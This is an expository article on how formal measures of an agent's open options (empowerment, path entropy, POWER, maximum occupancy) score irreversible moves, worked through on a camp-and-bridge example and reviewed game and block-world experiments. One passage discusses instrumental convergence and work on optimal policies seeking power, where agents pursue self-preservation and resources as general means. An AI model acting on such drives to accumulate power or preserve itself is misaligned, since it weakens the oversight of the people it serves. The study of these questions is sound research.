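# How measures of open options score irreversible gains and commitments

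## Moves that cannot be undone, and what it means to count options

An irreversible move is an action after which an agent can no longer reach some state that it could reach before. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Scrambling an egg is irreversible, and so is emigrating from a country that never readmits its emigrants. Researchers in information theory, physics and artificial intelligence have proposed several formal measures of how many futures an agent has open, and each can be used to score the losses and gains from an irreversible move. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Path entropy measures how varied its possible routes through the future are, POWER averages how well it could do over many possible goals, and reachability penalties lower its score for putting states or goals out of reach. A dead end scores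 badly on nearly all of these measures. Their scores diverge for moves that close off some futures but bring resources, capability or credibility in return.

Three kinds of move cannot be undone. The simplest is spending a stockpile. An expedition with one drum of fuel can use it for heat, for light or for a single long drive, and after the drive the fuel is gone. The second is going through a one-way door into a richer place, where the agent loses a place instead of a thing. A villager who moves to a city and can never afford the fare home has lost the village and gained the city. The third is commitment, or binding oneself in front of a rival, in which an agent removes some of its own later choices, often so that others will respond to the removal. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an opponent who was counting on a retreat now has to plan for a fight. The economist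 Thomas Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled hitting on this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes a version for software agents that can rewrite their own goals. Such an agent might make keeping its promises one of its final goals and let prospective partners verify the change.

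### Von Foerster's maxim

Before any of these measures of open options existed, the physicist Heinz von Foerster ended his lecture *On Constructing a Reality* (1973) with an "Ethical Imperative": "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Von Foerster was a founder of cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback, and he gave the lecture at a conference on environmental design. *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, a later paper by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, opens with the same line and applies empowerment to choosing moves in a box-pushing puzzle and a game modelled on Pac-Man.

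It is not obvious what von Foerster's maxim tells people to increase. In *Invitation to Recursioning*, which draws on conversations with von Foerster, Pangaro reports that he disliked the word "options" because it suggested a large number of arbitrary variations. He meant viable alternatives, each a way to act effectively given the agent's goals. A shop with forty near-identical toothpastes offers very few of these. *Undeciding the Decidable* instead reads the maxim as calling for more decisions to make, rather than more possibilities within each decision. A diner who picks a lunch every day makes the same number of decisions whether the menu has three dishes or eight. Von Foerster's *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991) gives this reading some support. He holds there that people really decide only those questions that no framework of rules has settled in advance, and that they are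 responsible for their answers.

It is also unclear whose choices should increase. Von Foerster later put the maxim into the first person, in a conversation with Bernhard Poerksen: "I always try to act so as to increase the number of choices." This wording comes from an editorial note to the online copy of von Foerster's *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc* (1995), which connects the change with his view that ethics concerns what I do and morality what I tell you to do. The first-person wording makes clear who should follow the maxim, but not who should gain choices. Pangaro takes it as advice to designers to give the people who use their products more choices. The formal measures usually count the agent's own choices.

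Spending, one-way doors and self-binding test the maxim because each lowers some count of choices and may raise another. Burning fuel leaves fewer choices today and perhaps more next month, and the maxim doesn't specify when to count them. A one-way door swaps one set of choices for another, so someone has to decide whether the new ones make up for the old, and whether number is the right basis for deciding. Self-binding looks like a violation, since the agent benefits from having fewer moves. One could defend the maxim by saying that the army that burned the bridge has gained a choice it lacked before, to hold the river bank without a battle. But this defense counts the outcomes the army can secure given how the enemy responds, rather than the moves available to the army.

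### States, actions and goals

Counting options exactly requires a model of what an agent can do. The standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards) is the Markov decision process, and all the measures can work on it. It consists of states, which are complete descriptions of a situation; actions, which the agent can take in each state; and a rule that gives the state that follows each action, or the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so if it will matter tomorrow whether a ticket is still valid, today's state has to include that information.

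A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents one possible goal for the agent. For example, a reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else represents the goal of being in the kitchen. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts with a process that has no reward function, then adds many different ones. This order suits counting options because the process alone determines what an agent could do, whatever its goal.

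Rewards arrive at different times, and the discount factor, written γ, sets how much the later ones count. It is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward that comes t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts 0.9³ = 0.729. With γ = 0.5 it counts 0.125. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step for ever, beginning now, has a total of

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ),

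which comes to 10 in the one case and 2 in the other. An optimal policy is one that makes this kind of total as large as possible for a given reward function, and the largest total attainable from a state is the state's optimal value.

At γ = 0, only the reward in the immediate future can influence the agent's choice. As γ approaches 1, the total above grows without limit, so at γ = 1 the comparison uses the average reward per step in the long run instead. Anything temporary then has no effect on the comparison, as Turner and colleagues point out. Such an agent would spend a hundred years in a tunnel to reach a slightly better place if it could stay there. Some of the measures do not discount but use a horizon, a fixed number of steps n beyond which nothing counts.

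### Reversibility and leverage

An action is reversible if the agent can get back to the state in which it took the action. This agrees with the definition of an irreversible move as one that makes some state unreachable. An agent that can get back can still reach every state it could reach before, while an agent that cannot has lost access to at least the state it left.

Reversibility is harder to judge when actions have uncertain results or are costly to undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds costs to two grades of reversibility that planning researchers had already defined. An action is weakly reversible if some route back exists after each of its possible results, though the agent may fail to complete it. It is strongly reversible if some policy guarantees the return, assuming that an action repeated forever will eventually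 produce each of its possible results. In the paper's example, every action a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning an item that has shipped, which costs 10. Putting an item in the cart may succeed, or may fail because the item has sold out, and in either case one action at a cost of 1 restores the earlier situation. After placing an order, the agent can cancel, search again and refill the cart for 3 if the item has not shipped, but recovery costs at least 12 if it has. The worst-case cost has no upper limit, because refilling the cart can fail any number of times before it succeeds. Both actions are strongly reversible, but Canonaco and colleagues would let the agent fill the cart on its own and might have it ask a person before it orders.

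*Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) gives a simple formal model of spending. An agent can walk left or right around a ring and can eat the one consumable on it when standing in the right spot. Both before and after eating, the agent can undo any walk by walking the other way. Eating moves it from one "reversible plane" to another, and it can never return. Both planes allow exactly the same walks, so the agent loses the consumable and gains no new places to go. The difficult cases are those in which the second plane is larger.

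Size of that kind is leverage, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes reliably, whether or not the agent can return to its past states. Turner and colleagues define power similarly, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They give the example that money is useful for many goals, while a physically restrained person can pursue few. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note that people will probably say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and that people also prefer being rich to being poor and being free to being in prison. They attribute all these preferences to preparedness, and hold that, everything else being equal, it is better to keep one's options open.

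But everything else is seldom equal, and these examples leave out the harder cases, where people have to give something up. Nobody had to do that for the corkscrew. A free person can do more than a prisoner and can also return more easily to where they were yesterday, so comparing them cannot show which advantage people care about. Other cases separate the two. A prisoner pacing a cell can undo every step but can do very little. A woman who puts her savings and her twenties into becoming a surgeon cannot recover either, but afterwards she can do a great deal that she could not do before.

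The distinction matters for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Stephen Omohundro's paper on the basic AI drives (2007) was an early work that listed both. In Bostrom's standard version of the thesis, some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. As stated, the thesis fits an agent that makes irreversible moves whenever they give it enough leverage as well as it fits one that avoids all such moves.

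### The bridge example

A small map is enough to compare those two agents. A camp has 3 rooms, and from any of them the agent can move to either of the others or stay where it is. The camp also has one load of fuel, which can serve only one purpose. The agent can burn it in any camp room to cross a bridge into corridor cell 1. The only move from cell 1 is to cell 2, and from cell 2 the agent can enter any of 8 far rooms. From each far room it can move to any other or stay where it is. The agent cannot return from the corridor to the camp, or from the far rooms to the corridor. It knows the map, and the result of every action is certain.

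Because of the corridor, the loss comes before the gain. The agent gives up all three camp rooms with its first step, has no choice to make in cell 1, and reaches a far room two steps later at the earliest. The horizon or the discount factor determines how much this delay matters.

In version A of the example, the crossing is always available, so an agent that stays in camp today can still cross tomorrow. In version B, the crossing disappears unless the agent takes it now. "Stay" covers every action that keeps the agent in camp, including moving to another room there, since the three rooms are alike.

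| | Still within reach after "stay" | Still within reach after "cross" |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3 camp rooms, the corridor, 8 far rooms | the corridor, 8 far rooms |
| Version B | 3 camp rooms | the corridor, 8 far rooms |

In version A, "stay" is reversible and "cross" is not. An agent that stays can still reach, a little later, everything it could have reached by crossing. In version B both moves are irreversible. An agent that stays permanently loses access to the far rooms, one that crosses permanently loses access to the camp, and no third action keeps both available. The state in version B therefore has to record whether the bridge is still open, so a camp room with an open bridge is a different state from the same room without one. Turner and colleagues remark that forks leading to separate sets of final destinations seem reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

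We compare how each measure scores the agent's position after "stay" and after "cross". After "stay" the agent is in a camp room, and after "cross" it is in corridor cell 1, with no fuel and the far rooms still ahead. Crossing therefore combines a one-way door with spending a stockpile, though the stockpile has no other use. Self-binding needs a different example, because this map has no other agent who could respond to the first one cutting off its own retreat.

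## Empowerment: the verdict depends on how far ahead the agent looks

Empowerment is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's next n actions can carry to what it senses at the end of them. The definition treats the world as a communication channel through which the agent sends itself messages, by choosing actions and then sensing the result. The more distinguishable messages it can send, the more control it has over what happens to it. If its actions make no difference to what it senses, its empowerment is zero.

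### Control measured in bits

The formula needs two ideas from information theory, entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures uncertainty. If S is what the agent will sense and p(s) is the probability of a particular reading s, the entropy of S is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

Eight equally likely readings have an entropy of 3 bits, and a reading that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If A is the sequence of actions the agent takes, then

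I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where H(S|A) is the average uncertainty about the reading that remains for someone who knows the actions.

Mutual information depends on the agent's habits. An agent that always turns left sends itself no information, however many other turns it could have taken. Empowerment leaves habits out by using the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

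Eₙ = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ).

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions, Sₙ is the reading after the last of them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions of action sequences. The value depends on the agent's starting state, so it can serve as a score for states.

Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one for a left lamp and one for a right lamp. If the wiring is reliable, the agent's choice of button determines which lamp comes on, and it has 1 bit of empowerment. If the wires cross at random one time in ten, it has 0.53 bits. If they cross half the time, it has none, even though it can still press both buttons and both lamps still work. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes empowerment informally as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states that the agent can bring about. That number is about 1.4 when the wires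 cross one time in ten.

When every action has one certain result, H(S|A) is 0 because the actions determine the reading. Empowerment is then the largest possible H(S), which the agent gets by making every reachable reading equally likely. Salge and colleagues derive from this that empowerment in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of distinct readings the agent can bring about. Two routes to the same place count once. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv describe an agent that can walk north, south, east or west among some walls. Its 64 three-step sequences lead to only 16 places, so it has 4 bits of empowerment instead of 6. If it picked sequences at random, it would reach some of those places more often than others. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) shows that the distribution that achieves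 the capacity corrects for this, so the agent reaches all the end states equally often.

### The case for holding tools and money

In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a guide for organisms that have no specific drive to follow. A single wrong action can kill an animal, and natural selection gives it very little feedback along the way, so it would benefit from a general-purpose sense of which situations are good. They wanted this sense to be universal, with the same calculation working for any body in any world, and local, with the organism needing to look only a limited number of steps ahead.

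Their examples are the sugar around a bacterium, which lets it live longer and reach more places; a chimpanzee's social status, which brings it more choice of mates; and the money in a person's bank account, which brings them more opportunities. Salge and colleagues give a similar example, a corkscrew, which they would rather own than not.

These arguments all support having things, but they give much less reason to use them. Money in the bank counts for everything it could buy, and after a purchase only one of those things is left. Salge and colleagues state that an agent computing its empowerment works out how it could affect the world without doing so. They also concede that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out a goal state unless that state is itself highly empowered. For example, an agent that values a corkscrew only for the options it provides has no reason to open wine with it.

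### Scoring the bridge example

Every result on the bridge map is certain, so empowerment can be scored by counting the end states the agent can reach. After "stay" in version A, the agent is in a camp room and the bridge is still open. In one step it can reach any of the 3 camp rooms or corridor cell 1, so it has 4 possible end states and an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With two steps it can also end in cell 2, and with three it can also end in any of the 8 far rooms, for a total of 13 end states. After "cross", the agent is in cell 1 and can only move to cell 2, so its one-step empowerment is 0. With two or more steps it can end in any of the 8 far rooms.

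| Position | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "stay", version A | 4 end states, 2.00 bits | 5 end states, 2.32 bits | 13 end states, 3.70 bits |
| After "stay", version B | 3 end states, 1.58 bits | 3 end states, 1.58 bits | 3 end states, 1.58 bits |
| After "cross", either version | 1 end state, 0 bits | 8 end states, 3.00 bits | 8 end states, 3.00 bits |

In version A, an agent that always moves to the position with the higher score stays if it looks one step ahead, crosses if it looks two steps ahead, and stays if it looks three or more. In version B, it stays if it looks one step ahead and crosses if it looks any further. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) observes that short-term and long-term empowerment will in general lead to different actions. In version A, however, they lead to the same action, and only the two-step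 horizon leads to a different one.

In version A, the agent crosses at n = 2 for a poor reason, since it gives up the camp to gain rooms it could already have reached. Those far rooms are two steps from cell 1 but three from the camp, so a two-step horizon includes them only from cell 1. Klyubin and colleagues note that empowerment jumps when a growing horizon first includes something new, such as an object the agent can move. Here the jump comes one step earlier from cell 1 than from the camp.

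That verdict could easily change if the corridor were longer. With k cells instead of 2, crossing would win only if n was exactly k and k was less than 5. With 5 cells, the two positions would tie at 8 end states each, and with 6 or more, staying would win at every horizon.

The flip in version B is better justified. An agent that stays there has lost the far rooms permanently, so a longer horizon can't make them reachable again. Once n is at least 2, the horizon reaches past the corridor and the comparison is always between 8 rooms and 3, so the verdict stays the same.

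### Why a far-sighted maximiser never crosses

At long horizons the verdict in version A doesn't depend on how good the far side is. With a million far rooms, staying would give log₂ 1,000,005 and crossing log₂ 1,000,000. The reason is general. Take any finite deterministic world in which the agent can stay put wherever it is. Over a long enough horizon, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can ever reach. No move can increase that number, because anything the agent can reach after the move it could already reach before, by making the move. A reversible move leaves the number unchanged and an irreversible one reduces it. So a far-sighted maximiser makes no irreversible move while it has a reversible one available. (The bridge map breaks the condition only in the corridor, where the agent can't wait.)

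If the agent can always get back to where it was, empowerment over a long enough horizon is the same in every state. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 squares in which five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to 46 reachable squares. In 100 steps the agent can get from any square to any other, so every square scores log₂ 100 bits.

In version A, the agent therefore keeps its option to cross forever and never uses it. Every day it faces the same two scores, 3.70 and 3, and counts the 8 far rooms among the places it could go. It would cross only if it learned that the bridge was about to close. It would then be in version B and would leave at once.

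*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates having options from using them. In its terms, potential empowerment is the capacity, and effective empowerment is the information that a particular way of behaving actually sends. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to a peak where many trails begin and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment sets off down the trails and varies which one they take. On the bridge map, the agent in camp would have to choose evenly among 13 end states to achieve its 3.70 bits at n = 3. Ten of those states lie beyond the bridge, so it would cross 10 times in 13. But an agent that uses the 3.70 bits only as a score for being in camp never crosses.

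Ji and colleagues also replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time governed by the discount factor γ, so that every future step counts but later ones count for less. They also let the agent react to what it sees along the way. The discounted horizon removes the odd verdict at n = 2 in version A, but the agent still holds its option forever. At γ = 0.9, staying scores 2.62 bits and crossing 2.43, and staying is ahead at every other γ between 0 and 1. In version B, crossing wins once γ is above about 0.38.

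Whether that is a fault depends on what the options are for. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with finitely many states, potential empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a reward function it learns later, provided the possible reward functions favour no direction over any other. This gives some formal support to preparedness. The guarantee fails if some kinds of goal are much more likely than others, and it fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have unlimited empowerment yet allow almost no adaptation. In version B, an agent whose future goals will nearly all concern the camp gains little from 3 bits' worth of far rooms.

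### Boxes that jam and ghosts that catch

Anthony and colleagues encountered the limits of a strict horizon in games. Their box puzzles come from Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a misplaced box can get stuck permanently. They gave the player no goal and tested whether it would still make the moves a person would make to prepare for an unknown task.

They replaced the strict horizon with a soft one made up of two stretches, n moves followed by m more. The player lists every sequence of n moves and works out all the ways each could continue for another m moves. It groups sequences whose possible futures overlap and treats each group as a strategy. From each group, it picks the sequence whose continuations contribute the most information over all n + m moves. When m = 0, the method reduces to ordinary empowerment.

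In the first puzzle, a box blocks the doorway to a second room. The player looked at all 256 sequences of four moves and could keep two. With m = 3, about 95% of the outcomes over 1,000 runs were split almost evenly between pushing the box to one side of the door, which clears the way, and pushing it into the doorway, which doesn't. With m = 5, the player left the box alone in 92.7% of the outcomes and stood beside it, still able to push it left or right. From there it could reach 38 states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) if it cleared the door at once. As in the camp, looking further ahead made the player put off the choice, so the door stayed blocked.

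The second puzzle has three boxes, each in its own small trap, and only one route gets each box out without jamming it. Fourteen moves allow 268 million sequences, which lead to 229 different states. Only 13 of the sequences get a box fully out. The player could keep four sequences, with m = 5. Over 100 runs, its selection included the best possible rescue of the first box 81% of the time, of the second 43% and of the third 69%. It covered all three boxes in 35% of the runs. The player had no instruction to save boxes, but jamming one permanently reduces the number of reachable states by removing every state in which that box is somewhere else.

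For the other game, Anthony and colleagues reduced Pac-Man to a maze with no pills and three ghosts that chase the player by the shortest route. The score is the number of steps the player survives. They tried n from 1 to 4 and m from 0 to 4, with 100 games from each of three starting positions. With m = 0, raising n did not help the player survive longer. Ordinary empowerment counts a state in which the player is dead as one more reachable state, as good as any other, so the player did not try to avoid the ghosts. With m = 1, the player began to run away, because being caught would leave it no options in the second stretch. It survived longer still as m grew.

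The trouble in the m = 0 games arises partly because the player chose the sequences that contributed most to its current empowerment. The agent on the bridge map instead scores the position it will be in after its next move, so it gives a fatal move a low score straight away.

A soft horizon does not always make an agent avoid one-way moves. Anthony and colleagues in effect tested this with a player standing on a wall between two rooms, who could drop into either room but could not climb back. With n = 2 and m = 2, soft-horizon empowerment took the player off the wall in all 1,000 runs, into the eastern room 51.8% of the time and the western room otherwise. A simpler algorithm, which counted the places the player could reach afterwards, kept the player on the wall in 34.2% of its runs. By the ordinary count, the player gained nothing by dropping, since the positions the simpler algorithm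 chose, on or off the wall, all offered nine reachable places, or 3.17 bits. Anthony and colleagues attribute the difference to the way their method forecasts the second stretch, which favours leaving the wall.

They then made the eastern room unreliable. In half of the runs, moves there went in the wrong direction: north took the player south, south took it east, east took it west and west took it north. The player could not tell beforehand which kind of run it was in. Soft-horizon empowerment now chose the western room every time. The simpler algorithm hardly changed its choices, because the player could still reach just as many places in the east, only without knowing which action led where. Soft-horizon empowerment therefore has an advantage over plain counting when a move is one-way, because the agent can't come back if it lacks control on the other side.

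### Agents that dig and build

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes experiments in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft, where agents could dig, carry a block and put it down. Before each turn, the agent tried every available action in a perfect model of the world. It ran 1,000 random 15-step sequences from each result, counted the different places where they ended, and took the action with the highest count.

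For an agent that can't climb, digging down is irreversible. Such an agent started on top of five layers of earth and usually stayed there for 1,000 turns. Its score still included most of the positions below it, because it could have dug down to them. This is the same permanent option as in version A, though the experiment wasn't designed to show it. An agent that could climb usually dug, then used the blocks to build staircases so that it could move up and down freely.

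The paper mentions a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent could return to where it started. On the bridge map, the camp would score 1.58 bits by this measure in both versions. Cell 1 would have no states to count, since no state leads back there. An agent using this measure would refuse to cross even in version B, where crossing offers 8 rooms and staying offers 3. The variant removes the credit for options the agent will never use, but it also rules out one-way gains of any size.

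In a second experiment, a line of deadly lava cut the agent off from the larger part of its world. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, laid it over the lava and walked across. Each step raised its count, so even an agent that planned only one move ahead built the bridge. The agent could cross the bridge in both directions, so it reached new ground without losing access to the old.

In a third experiment, lava spread over the surface every five turns, so doing nothing gradually became worse. No agent died in about 50 trials. Most often, the agents built a small island, but some dug a cave and closed it above them. When an agent dropped into its cave, its score became very low for every action it could take. It then dug tunnels until it had more places to go than an agent on an island. This resembles the corridor in version B, since the agent first lost options and then gained a larger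 space. The agent's old position on the surface was also not going to last.

The random sampling in these experiments can hide irreversible losses. A sample of a thousand sequences can easily miss a place that only a few exact sequences reach, so the agent's score may not change at all if it permanently loses access to that place.

### What the agent can sense

Empowerment measures information that reaches the agent's sensors, so changing the sensors can change the score even when the world stays the same. Salge and colleagues show this using five-step empowerment for an agent on a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box and see it, the score is higher near the box, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the score is the same everywhere. If the agent can't push the box, the box blocks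 its movement and the score is lower nearby, whether or not the agent can see the box.

This can also reverse the verdict on the bridge map. Suppose fog covers the far side, so that all 8 rooms there look alike. Crossing then always leads to the same reading, so it scores 0 at every horizon. In version B, the agent now stays in camp for every n, because staying scores 1.58 bits, even though it could still move freely in the fog. An agent that uses empowerment to judge a one-way door gives no credit for differences it could create but not perceive.

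Sensing more can make empowerment less useful. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that can sense every action it has ever taken. Each sequence of actions then produces its own reading, wherever it leads, so all states get the same score. An agent shut in a closet would have as much empowerment as one in an open field, provided it could try as many actions. It would also be indifferent to burning its fuel. The designer therefore has to decide which differences count before using empowerment to measure a loss. In the block world, for instance, only the agents' own location counted, so destroying a block affected their empowerment only if it changed where they could go.

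### End states and the routes to them

Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose the horizon n, and that this choice takes no account of the agent's discount factor γ. Letting n grow without limit doesn't always solve the problem, because empowerment may not converge. Suppose an agent moves between a lobby and two side rooms. From the lobby it must enter one of the rooms, and from either room it must return to the lobby. An agent that starts in the lobby has two possible end states when n is odd and one when n is even, so its empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0 bits as n grows. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, and point out that POWER, their average over many goals, does converge as γ approaches 1.

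*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, conjectures that a function of empowerment gives a lower bound on POWER. The idea is that an agent able to reach many states at a given step can at least pick the best of them for that step.

Their other counterexample concerns the stops along the way. A traveller passes through one of two towns and ends the journey in one of two cities. On the first network, each town has a road to only one city, and the two roads lead to different cities. On the second, each town has roads to both cities. On either network, the traveller can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at both one and two steps. But someone who wants to see a particular town and then a particular city can always do so on the second network, while on the first that town may not have a road to that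 city.

Turner and colleagues suggest that one could fix this by measuring the capacity from the agent's actions to the whole sequence of states it passes through, not just the last one. The first network then has two possible paths and a capacity of 1 bit, while the second has four paths and a capacity of 2 bits.

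## Path entropy: counting routes instead of destinations

Path entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole future paths from a state, up to a horizon. It measures how unpredictable the path is, including the route as well as the end state, so walking round the block clockwise and walking round it anticlockwise count as two paths. Computing it requires a rule for how the agent and its surroundings behave, often a random one. Path entropy depends on how the agent will move, whereas empowerment depends on the best way it could choose its actions.

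### A force towards open futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, turned this quantity into a force. In ordinary physics, an entropic force pulls a system towards conditions it can realise in more ways. A stretched rubber band contracts largely because its molecules have many more crumpled shapes than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced the arrangements a system can have at one moment with the paths it can take over a period of length τ. The causal path entropy of a present state x is then

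S(x, τ) = −k Σ p(path | x) ln p(path | x),

where the sum runs over all paths of duration τ that begin at x, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which puts the result into physical units. (For continuous paths the sum becomes an integral.) The force is

F = T ∇S(x, τ).

The gradient ∇S points in the direction that increases path entropy fastest, and T, the "causal path temperature", sets how hard the force pushes that way.

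The force vanishes if τ shrinks to zero or if the dynamics are the same everywhere. It also vanishes if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because each state then has only one possible future and its path entropy is zero. In the simulations, the randomness came from a heat bath that jostled the parts of the system the force acted on.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In the first, a particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. In the second, a cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it upright, a position from which the cart needs little energy to send the pole to any other angle. The third copied tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc, standing for the animal, could not fit into a tube that held a small disc. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which drove the first one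 out, and could then push the freed disc around. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments lined up and pushed down together on the two handles of a string, which pulled an object to where both could reach it.

Wissner-Gross told Live Science, in *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, that the software "self-determines what its own objective is". The researchers gave these systems no goal, but they made many other choices. They applied the force to the cart but not the pole, and to the animal disc but not the tool. They set τ and T, and found interesting behaviour only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energies and τ was longer than its natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle. In the cooperation puzzle, they chose masses and drag that made pulling together far more effective than pulling separately,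 and starting positions that required the discs to time their pushes. They also measured the variety of paths over every moving part, so a disc freed from its tube added to the count. Nothing in physics subjects a real particle to such a force; the researchers "just imposed" it, as the science writer Philip Ball (2013) put it in an early account.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raised a more damaging objection. If the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps:

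Sₙ(s) = h(s) + Σ p(s′|s) Sₙ₋₁(s′).

Here h(s) is the uncertainty about the next step from state s, and the second term is the average path entropy of the states that might follow. In the simulations, the noise had the same strength everywhere, so each step added the same amount of entropy wherever the system was. Every state then has the same path entropy, so the gradient is zero and there is no force. Absorbing walls would change this, but these walls reflected the particle. Kappen concluded that the theory could not explain the particle or the cart. It might still explain the two puzzles if part of the system was hidden, since the next step would then depend on more than the visible state, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not mention such a condition. The path entropy also diverges in continuous time. Kappen suggested fixing this by measuring paths relative to some reference motion, but the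 original paper never specifies one.

This objection applies to those simulations, not to path entropy in general. If some places offer more next steps than others, h(s) varies from place to place, and so does the path entropy.

### Scoring the bridge example

The bridge map is deterministic, so the randomness has to come from the agent. If the agent picks each available move with equal probability, h(s) is the logarithm of the number of moves. A camp room with the bridge open has 4 moves and adds 2 bits, while cell 1 has a single move and adds nothing. Cell 2 and the far rooms each have 8 moves and add 3 bits.

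In version A, one step from camp gives 2 bits. After "cross", the first step adds nothing and each later one adds 3 bits. With two steps from camp, the agent has a 3 in 4 chance of still being in camp for the second step and a 1 in 4 chance of being in cell 1, so the total is 2 + ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 3.5 bits. With three steps, the total is 2 + ¾ × 3.5 + ¼ × 3 = 5.375 bits.

| Position | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 10 |
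|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "stay", version A | 2.00 | 3.50 | 5.38 | 7.53 | 23.45 |
| After "stay", version B | 1.58 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 6.34 | 15.85 |
| After "cross", either version | 0 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 | 27.00 |

In both versions, staying scores higher over one or two steps and crossing over three or more. In version A, the lead from crossing grows towards 4 bits. An agent wandering at random in camp takes the bridge one time in four, so it needs four steps on average to leave. Those steps add 8 bits, while four steps among the far rooms would add 12. In version B, an agent that stays can never leave, so the lead grows by 1.42 bits with every step.

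For version A, this is the opposite of what empowerment gives at long horizons. The number of places the agent could end up stops growing once the horizon covers the whole map, but path entropy grows for as long as the agent keeps moving. Its growth rate is therefore what matters at long horizons, and that rate is higher among the far rooms than in camp. An agent in camp can still reach those rooms, but path entropy grows more slowly during the steps it spends in camp first.

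The quality of the far side therefore affects which choice scores higher, unlike with long-horizon empowerment. The lead in version A would approach 72 bits with a million far rooms, but staying would score higher at every horizon if there were four or fewer. A longer corridor only delays the switch, because an agent that leaves camp later has to walk the same corridor.

Another option is to give every path, rather than every move, the same probability. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the causal entropic principle this way, as assuming maximum ignorance about which path an agent will take. Version A has 4, 13 and 47 paths of one, two and three steps from camp, and 1, 8 and 64 from cell 1. The verdicts are the same, but the lead now approaches 2.32 bits instead of 4.

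Neither calculation counts the ability to return, or the number of places in itself. In a ring of a thousand rooms where the agent must step left or right each time, each step adds 1 bit. In a camp of three rooms with no bridge, each step adds 1.58 bits. Over a long enough horizon, path entropy is higher in the camp, so an agent that maximised it would leave the ring for the camp through a one-way door, even though it could never return.

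### The maximum occupancy principle

The agent in these calculations moves at random and has no say in how its paths are distributed. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, let the agent choose its own randomness. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent acts so as to make its future paths of actions and states as varied as possible. It maximises

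V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)],

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs over all future steps t. H(A|sₜ) measures how varied the agent's choice of action is in the state it has reached, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) how uncertain the result of that action is. The weights α and β say how much each kind of variety counts, and γ is the discount factor.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the use of entropy from a few requirements. An unlikely path should bring a larger gain than a likely one, the gain should change smoothly with the path's probability p, and the expected gain over a path should be the sum of the gains over its parts. Only a multiple of −log p satisfies them all.

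In a deterministic world the β term is zero. With α = 1 and entropy in bits, the best attainable value satisfies

V(s) = log₂ Σ 2^(γV(s′)),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that the agent can reach in one step. It moves to each of them with probability proportional to 2^(γV(s′)), so it favours moves that lead to more varied futures but doesn't rule out the others.

On the bridge map at γ = 0.9, cell 1 is worth 27 bits. A camp room is worth 25.35 bits in version A and, once the bridge has gone, 15.85 bits in version B. In version A, crossing scores higher whenever γ is above 2/3, and in version B, whenever γ is above about 0.53. In version A at γ = 0.9, the agent in camp has a 48% chance of taking the bridge at each step, compared with 25% for an agent moving at random, and a 99.9% chance of crossing within ten steps. In version B, the occupancy agent has a 99.7% chance of taking its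 only opportunity to cross.

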